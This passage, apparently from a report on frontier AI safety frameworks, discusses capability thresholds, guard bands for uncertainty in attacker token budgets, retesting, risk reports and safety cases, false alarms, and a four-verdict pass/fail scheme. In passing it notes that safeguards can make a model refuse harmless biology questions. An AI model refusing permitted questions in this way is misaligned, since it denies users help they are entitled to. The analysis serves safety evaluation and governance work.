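Retesting after release can change the decision, since a developer that first tested with 2 million tokens might later find the 30% rate and add safeguards. It also reduces the guard band the developer needs at the start. If attackers' budgets double every six months, *g* is 10.8 points with yearly tests and 5.4 with tests every six months. But retesting only helps if the framework specifies what follows from a higher score and the developer can still restrict the model, which it can't do once the weights are published.

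### Relying less on thresholds

If a threshold is this hard to measure, perhaps developers should base fewer decisions on it. They could write a risk report or a safety case that covers all the evidence, including how well the safeguards work. A 20% cut-off leaves out most of what such a document could include for the hypothetical model: both success rates, which attackers could afford 50 million tokens, and an estimate of how many of them the safeguards would stop.

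Developers could also adopt some safeguards whatever the score. Anthropic came close to this with Claude Opus 5, which it treated as past the novice weapons threshold although it wasn't sure. Under the loss-based rule, if the burden of a safeguard is a thousandth of the harm it would prevent, a developer should leave it out only if it can show that the chance of danger is below about 0.1%, and few tests can show that. It is often better to install light safeguards, such as monitoring for attempts to misuse a model, without arguing about scores. A long halt is much more burdensome, so evidence about the model's capability matters more in deciding whether to impose one.

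The main objection is that these approaches remove a fixed commitment. If a developer has promised to act at 20% under a stated protocol, outsiders can tell whether it kept its word. In a risk report, the developer can, without breaking any rule, call a risk acceptable that it would have rejected last year. Always-on safeguards also leave open when the developer must add stronger ones or stop.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that writing a good safety case used to show that people understood the system. Now that developers are short of time and can have AI produce the documents, they may have a coherent safety case that nobody understands well enough to make the decision.

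Barrett and colleagues want decision-makers to state what they understand, what they don't and whether the gaps matter. Decision-makers would also have to show that they can explain the argument, challenge it and predict the effects of a change. An executive who approved the hypothetical model's release, for example, should be able to say what a larger token budget would do to its score. Barrett and colleagues designed tests of this kind for a fictional robotics company but haven't yet tried them on anyone.

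The objection about commitment is strong enough that a risk report shouldn't replace thresholds entirely. A developer can keep a minimum rule, such as mandatory safeguards once any valid score reaches 20%, and let the risk report add safeguards but never remove the required ones. The report can then make up for a test that was too weak, but the developer can't use it to argue away an alarming score. Because the rule makes the developer keep safeguards that a good argument might show to be unnecessary, the developer needs a formal way to revise it, preferably between models and with outside review.

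### Do wide margins cause constant false alarms?

One objection to wide margins is that they cause false alarms. In the comparison of the six rules, three flag a harmless model at least 58% of the time with 40 tasks. If most alarms are false, staff will stop taking them seriously, and a developer will be tempted to rewrite a threshold that every new model seems to cross.

Much of this comes from the test's small size. The upper-bound rule's false alarms almost disappear with 200 tasks, and the risk from weighing losses falls from 99% with 40 tasks to about 20% with 200 and 2% with 400. Enlarging the test should therefore come before narrowing the margin.

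Adding tasks doesn't reduce false alarms under the guard band for later gains, because the acceptance limit of 9.2% is below the harmless model's true rate of 10%. With 400 tasks, the false-alarm risk would rise to about 70%, because the test would measure the 10% more accurately. To justify a smaller *g* for this model, the developer needs evidence that it won't gain much from larger budgets, such as a success curve that has levelled off under several strong harnesses. The hypothetical model with the rising curve would still need the full band.

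The number of false alarms also depends on how many models are close to the cut-off. In Jiang and Yang's manufacturing example, a safety margin for a sample of 32 parts raises the required index from 1.33 to 1.62. Of the 880 product measurements they studied, about 11% were within that distance of 1.33. AI developers can't expect such a low share, because each new model tends to be more capable than the last, so successive models will eventually pass through the margin.

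Because capabilities keep growing, many false alarms will just be early. If a capability measure doubles every four months, a margin of a factor of 2 triggers the safeguards about four months before they are necessary. Introducing them early has drawbacks, such as the model refusing to answer harmless biology questions, but the developer would have had to build them soon anyway.

Developers can also make each alarm less costly by using more than two verdicts. ILAC describes a scheme with four: pass, conditional pass, conditional fail and fail. With the 20% cut-off and a band of 12.6 points on each side, the results would be:

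| Score | Verdict | A possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Below 7.4% | Pass | Release, with the next test on schedule |
| 7.4% to 20% | Conditional pass | Release with extra monitoring and a larger test by a fixed date |
| 20% to 32.6% | Conditional fail | Add the safeguards while the larger test runs |
| Above 32.6% | Fail | Add the safeguards and keep them |

The hypothetical model's 30% result would be a conditional fail. Its 5% result with 2 million tokens would still be a pass, so this scheme also needs a minimum token budget. A conditional pass should expire if the developer misses the date for the larger test, or it could become a permanent exemption.
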